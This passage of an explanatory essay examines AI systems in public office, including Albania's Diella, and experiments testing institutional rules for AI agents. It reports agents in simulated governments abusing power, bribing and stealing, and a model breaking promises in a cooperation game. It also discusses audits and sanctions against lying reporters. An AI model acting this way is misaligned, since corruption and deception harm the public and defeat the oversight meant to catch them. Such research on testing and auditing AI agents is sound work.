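Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes Rama describing a limited role for Diella at the November event. He expects Diella and a second assistant, Gjon, to take over much more of the procurement process, but he said that people will still make the decisions and that losing bidders will be able to check the paperwork by hand. If so, Diella would prepare decisions for which somebody else answers. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* notes that the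 2025 decree already gave the prime minister direct responsibility.

One serious argument for giving an AI system more than this is that software can't take bribes and can apply the same criteria to every bid. But people who can be bribed may write the criteria, choose the data and maintain the system, so its results could still be corrupt. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. Nobody had been indicted, and the tenders didn't include Diella's own development.

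A defender of AI office-holders might reply that companies aren't human either, yet they can own property, sign contracts and be fined. Penalties can also change how AI agents behave, as fines did in the simulated Cournot market. An AI minister could in principle have an insurance fund to compensate bidders it had wronged. But a company's fines cost its owners money, and its directors can lose their jobs or go to prison. If an AI minister paid from a public fund, taxpayers would bear the cost, and the people who configured it might lose nothing.

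Holding office also means explaining your decisions to people who can remove you. Parliament could question an AI avatar and vote to switch it off, but the prime minister who appointed it could launch a replacement the next day with the same model and the same criteria. For now, then, a person has to hold the office, though an AI system can do much of the work.

IntelliNews reports that Albania's government has promised to make Diella's decisions auditable but hasn't fully set out how it will oversee tenders. Besides access to the paperwork, a losing bidder will need the name of the official who approved the award, that official's reasons for accepting Diella's assessment, and a review body that can reopen the tender before the winner starts work.

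## How to test an institution before relying on it

An appeal can correct a mistaken ruling only after it has harmed someone, so the retailers' association would want to test its MSI before agents rely on it. Suppose that in a trial, agents handle officials' messages better once they can query the MSI. The improvement may come from the MSI's rules, from a newer model that the association gave the agents for the trial, or from the extra computing the MSI uses on each case. If the cause is the newer model or the extra computing, the association could get the same benefit without an assembly or juries.

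### Rules, models and extra computation

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) had language models do office tasks in workflows based on seven historical governments. In the Tang-dynasty workflow, a reviewer could send a plan back for revision. With the model MiniMax M2.5, this workflow scored 88.2%, compared with 31.1% for a single agent. However, it used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), so extra computation could explain much of the gain.

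The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are better evidence that rules matter. A workflow modelled on Edo-period Japan, in which agents worked in parallel, scored 87.7%. A single agent scored 63.8% and used slightly more tokens. But the Tang workflow scored only 27.2% with Gemini, and with a third model, Kimi K2.5, its reviewer rejected some plans up to 15 times in a row until most tasks ran out of steps. A procedure that helps one model may therefore harm another. (Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once. On a harder set of tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from about 60 percentage points to between 8 and 12.)

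Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and groups of agents the same budget of reasoning tokens. On questions that required combining several facts, the single agent did best or about as well as the best group at every budget except the smallest. One reason is that agents in a group work from each other's messages, which can't contain more information about the answer than the material they summarise. If Y is the correct answer, C is everything the single agent can read and M is the messages, then

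I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Groups can still do better when the material is so long or confusing that a single agent uses it badly. On a different test, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that groups gained 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points at comparable computation.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) uses a simple control for extra computation. Eight agents attempt a task without communicating, and the same model then picks one of their answers. If eight communicating agents score higher, the advantage probably comes from how they coordinate.

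The inequality also assumes that the single agent has all the evidence. A purchasing agent usually doesn't, because the supplier, the inspectors and the official each know different things.

### Han's four rules and the broken signal

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, studies how groups bring such scattered evidence together. Han defines an institution as four rules, which the MSI can illustrate:

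- **Who may report (ρ):** the supplier may submit its inspection report.
- **What counts as evidence (V):** the MSI admits the report only if the inspectorate confirms that it is genuine.
- **How the shared record changes (U):** a new inspection replaces an older one.
- **How the decider sees the record (Φ):** jurors read the allegation and the inspection report side by side.

If r is the latest set of reports and p is the shared record, then

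new p = U(old p, V(r)),

and the decider acts on Φ(new p). This definition covers how a group establishes facts. It leaves out how the group decides which behaviour is acceptable, so it describes only part of a normative institution.

To test whether the rules work for the reason their designers think, Han keeps every step of the workflow but breaks the signal it depends on. The association could do this by shuffling inspection reports between suppliers. Agents would still send queries and receive rulings, but the evidence would be useless. Suppose it got these results (the numbers are invented):

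| Version | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 60% |
| Agent alone, with as much computing as the MSI uses | 66% |
| Agent with the MSI | 85% |
| Agent with the MSI, inspection reports shuffled | 64% |
| Stronger agent alone | 80% |

The MSI adds 25 percentage points when its evidence is sound and 4 when it isn't. Han's measure is the difference,

Γ = 25 − 4 = 21,

so most of the improvement depends on the evidence and not on the extra steps. The weaker agent with the MSI also beats the stronger agent alone by 5 points. If the shuffled version had scored 84%, the association would have had no reason to think that the inspection reports helped.

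### When rules beat a bigger model

In one of Han's tasks, 16 cards carried clues about which of 12 letters was correct, and no agent saw enough cards to work it out alone. The institution dealt four different cards to each of four agents, checked their reports against the cards and combined them in one table. With all the clues in the table, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, always found the right letter. Its accuracy was 58 percentage points higher than that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which had the same cards and number of calls but no such table. When the institution dealt only two cards each to three agents, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 26%, because most of the decisive clues were missing from the table.

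In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting and debate preserved the false consensus, while the institution checked each claim against the original record. The small model beat the large one by 0.68 on this task. An MSI would face the same problem if twenty complaints about a supplier were all copied from one politician's post.

Han also tested the checking step alone, using a correctly formatted report that contradicted the record. Checking the content raised accuracy by 0.50 compared with checking only the format. An MSI that only checked whether complaint forms were complete would miss most of this benefit.

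These gaps are large partly because Han designed each task around a known fault and then supplied the remedy. Each task also has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether to drop a supplier over an unproven allegation. Both Llama models date from 2024. Han matched the number of calls but not the number of tokens.

### When the rules add nothing

Han gave newer models three other tasks: keeping a record up to date, finding the agent with the right expertise, and dealing with strategic reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could work out from the raw information what the institution would have told it, so Γ was zero in all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed less help from the institution, and DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a lot. Han ran only ten trials of each task and didn't test these models on the card or false-consensus tasks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.58 and 0.68 gaps would remain with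 current models.

An MSI should therefore repeat its tests whenever agents get a new model, and consider dropping steps the model no longer needs. Some steps would be worth keeping anyway, because a supplier can read and challenge a published rule about evidence but can't easily challenge reasoning inside a model.

Sanctions failed for a different reason, which is that they only work if auditors can detect lies. In Han's simulation, where reporters could lie for private gain, auditing 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 0.265 to 0.535, which was better than giving unaudited reporters more accurate information. But when auditors couldn't tell lies from honest reports, the gain was exactly zero at all four levels of sanction. This follows from the design of the simulation, which never penalizes a lie that nobody can detect. Likewise, the MSI could threaten heavy penalties for false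 allegations about working conditions, but they would deter nobody if inspectors couldn't enter the factory.

The liars in this experiment were simple programs. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models the chance to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how language models that lie would respond to audits.

### Corruption in simulated governments

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave AI agents posts in government bodies such as the treasury, parliament and central bank. They tested six models under three stylised authority structures, which don't represent real countries. The one they call communist concentrates executive power, the socialist one has an elected legislature and a planning commission, and the federal one separates the branches of government.

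A second AI model judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. A run counted as a governance failure if the judge found at least one clear abuse of power. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, with the percentage containing severe corruption, such as serious bribery or theft, in brackets:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 (50) | 30 (10) | 75 (17) | 64 (26) |
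| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 (10) | 10 (0) | 80 (40) | 43 (17) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 (60) | 70 (30) | 90 (50) | 87 (47) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 (70) | 100 (80) | 90 (70) | 97 (73) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 (80) | 100 (50) | 100 (100) | 100 (77) |
| **Average** | 88 (62) | 68 (45) | 89 (63) | |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's figures don't support their conclusion that, except for models that fail every time, structure matters more than the choice of model. Average failure rates range from 43% to 100% across models but only from 68% to 89% across structures. Leaving out the 4B model, as they suggest, hardly changes the comparison. Even among the three models with the most room to vary (GPT-5 mini, Claude and the smallest Qwen), the ranges are about equal, at 43 points across models and 45 across structures. Choosing these three also favours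 structure, because it drops the models for which structure made little difference.

The researchers suggest that more capable models can overwhelm institutional limits, since failures generally rose with size among the smaller Qwen models. But the 9B model did no worse than the 4B one and had fewer runs with severe corruption. Claude and GPT-5 mini are much more capable than any of these Qwen models, yet failed less. The researchers also credit distributed oversight for the socialist template's lower rates, but the federal template had courts, a legislature and an audit office and did about as badly as the communist one.

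Each cell has only 8 to 12 runs. Claude failed in one of ten runs under the socialist template, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to 45%. The templates also differed in several ways at once, including the number of agents (21, 23 and 28).

The AI judge is another source of uncertainty. On 200 segments that people also rated, people agreed with 82% of its flags, and it found 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their reported rates are slightly too low. This may hold for segments but not for whole runs, because one false flag can make a clean run count as a failure. With roughly 150 segments per run, a judge that wrongly flagged one clean segment in 200 would fail about 53% of clean runs. Claude's 10% rate under the socialist template suggests that false flags were rarer than this, at least in those runs. Having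 people read a sample of whole runs would give a better estimate.

The study is still a good reason to test agents in an official role before giving them real authority, because some models behaved very differently under different templates. To find out which rule makes the difference, researchers could keep the same agents and add only an independent auditor. They would need about 40 runs with the auditor and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 60% to 30%.

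### Matched populations

Törnberg proposes a research programme in which researchers give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources and vary only the rules. For example, one population of research agents might have to review other agents' papers before publishing their own, while review is voluntary in another. Researchers could plant errors in some papers and count how many each population catches. They would also test rules in combination, since two rules that work well separately may interfere with each other.

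Törnberg would measure what a population achieves separately from whether it keeps to its authorised goals. The agents in the July 2026 incident shared discoveries very effectively, so their arrangements might have scored highly on a test of capability alone. The programme is still a proposal, and he reports no results yet from MoltJournal.

Others have already run small experiments of this kind, including the Cournot experiment. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, varied only the trading rules. Four buyers valued a product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible trades would create a total gain of 120. Agents achieved 88.6% of that gain on average when a central market collected and matched everyone's bids, but 56.4% when the rules paired buyers and sellers at random for a single round of bargaining.

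The numbers make it possible to separate losses caused by the market's rule from losses caused by how the agents respond to it. If everyone in the bargaining market offered exactly what the product was worth to them, random pairing would still produce poor matches, and the expected gain would be about 101, or 84% of the maximum. Agents lost a further 28 points by holding out for better prices. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 81%, close to the 84% limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 33%. Redesigning the market would help with the loss from poor matches, but a better negotiator could recover much of the loss from holding out.

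In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added institutions one at a time to a game in which agents could contribute to a common pot. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of rounds before a manager could punish it, and in every round after that. Qwen Plus went from never contributing to contributing in 56% to 76% of rounds, but it kept breaking its promises about how much it would give. Elections rarely removed a manager, and groups made up of a single model kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections. These figures are rough, because each set-up had only five trials and even the smallest contribution counted as cooperation.

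Such results can also depend on details that most people wouldn't think of as rules. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues changed only the format of an agent's description, for example from prose to a table. This shifted one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by 1 point. An association comparing two appeal procedures should therefore repeat the experiment with reworded instructions and several models.

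Matched populations of AI agents are less useful for predicting how people will behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment on cooperation, using AI agents in place of people. The best-fitting model reproduced the early decline in cooperation and its later levelling off. But in one version, individual cooperation rates varied much less among agents (standard deviation 0.07) than among people (0.17). A procedure that works for such similar agents could fail in a town with a few very stubborn residents.

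### Measures for a real institution

The retailers' association could begin with a shadow trial, in which the MSI issues rulings but people make the decisions as before. If the results were good, randomly chosen retailers could start following the rulings while the others carried on as usual. The association should publish its pass marks beforehand, so that it can't lower them after seeing the results. It could use these measures:

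| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Send random cases to human juries that haven't seen the MSI's ruling | Juries often disagree on close cases |
| **Consistency** | Resubmit cases with irrelevant details changed, such as the supplier's name or the order of the evidence | A model can make the same mistake every time |
| **Representation** | Ask people in each affected group whether the draft standard takes their view into account | A high average can hide a neglected minority |
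| **Successful appeals** | Compare reversals with the errors that random audits find, and record delays and remedies | Suppliers may not know that they can appeal |
| **Resistance to manipulation** | Pay outside teams to try to change rulings about fictional suppliers | Real attackers may have more time and money |
| **Acceptance by losers** | Survey suppliers that lost, and record whether they comply, appeal or leave | People may accept a ruling that was wrong |

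*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a useful standard for accuracy when people disagree. The test leaves out one human judge at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the others. The model passes if it does better than at least half of the people, with an allowance for its lower cost. The association could apply the test to jurors' individual opinions before they discuss a case, but passing wouldn't show that the model could predict what they would decide together.

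For representation, the lowest score among groups matters more than the average. If 96% of participants say that the standard takes account of their view, the other 4% could be scattered individuals or an entire religious minority.

The manipulation test should estimate how much it would cost to manipulate the MSI. If a team can get a competitor's supplier dropped by spending $2,000 on false complaints, and the contract is worth $40,000 in profit, somebody will eventually do this for real, however accurate the MSI is on ordinary cases. The association shouldn't average the six measures into one score, because high accuracy could hide this weakness.

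Acceptance is the hardest to interpret, because people in an earlier experiment trusted a result that the researchers had invented. The association could compare how readily suppliers accepted losing when the ruling was correct and when an audit later found it was wrong. If there was no difference, the MSI might just be good at persuading people.

AI ratings of how well an assembly deliberates would be a poor addition to the list. Jang and colleagues found that simulated groups in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as high as other groups on nearly every measure of discussion quality. Agents that couldn't see one another's arguments also scored well on justification and respect.

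### Why simulation can't establish legitimacy

Suppose the association simulates every supplier in the country, and 95% of the simulated suppliers accept its MSI. That would be a forecast of what real suppliers might say, and probably a poor one, because simulated citizens have matched real ones badly. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't authorise the MSI, just as a poll that predicted every vote correctly wouldn't put a candidate in office. Suppliers, like voters, have to make the choice themselves and can change their minds until they do.

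Someone who bases legitimacy on hypothetical consent might disagree. If power is rightful when reasonable people would agree to it, a good simulation could be evidence that they would. This argument has some force, but the simulation's designers would have to decide what counts as reasonable and which suppliers to include, and real suppliers might dispute those decisions. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulated publics because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance.

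Simulated voting has the same limit. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which AI agents propose laws, vote on them and live under the results. Researchers can learn which laws keep the simulated fishery going, but even a unanimous vote by the agents would not give anyone the right to impose those laws on people who fish. As Törnberg points out, experiments can show whether agents keep to a given objective but not whether the objective is legitimate.

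*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses and run tests before field experiments. Simulations can also be useful for finding faults. For example, if a simulation shows that the three largest retailers could block every complaint about themselves, the association can confirm this by reading its charter, and should change the charter before asking suppliers to approve it.
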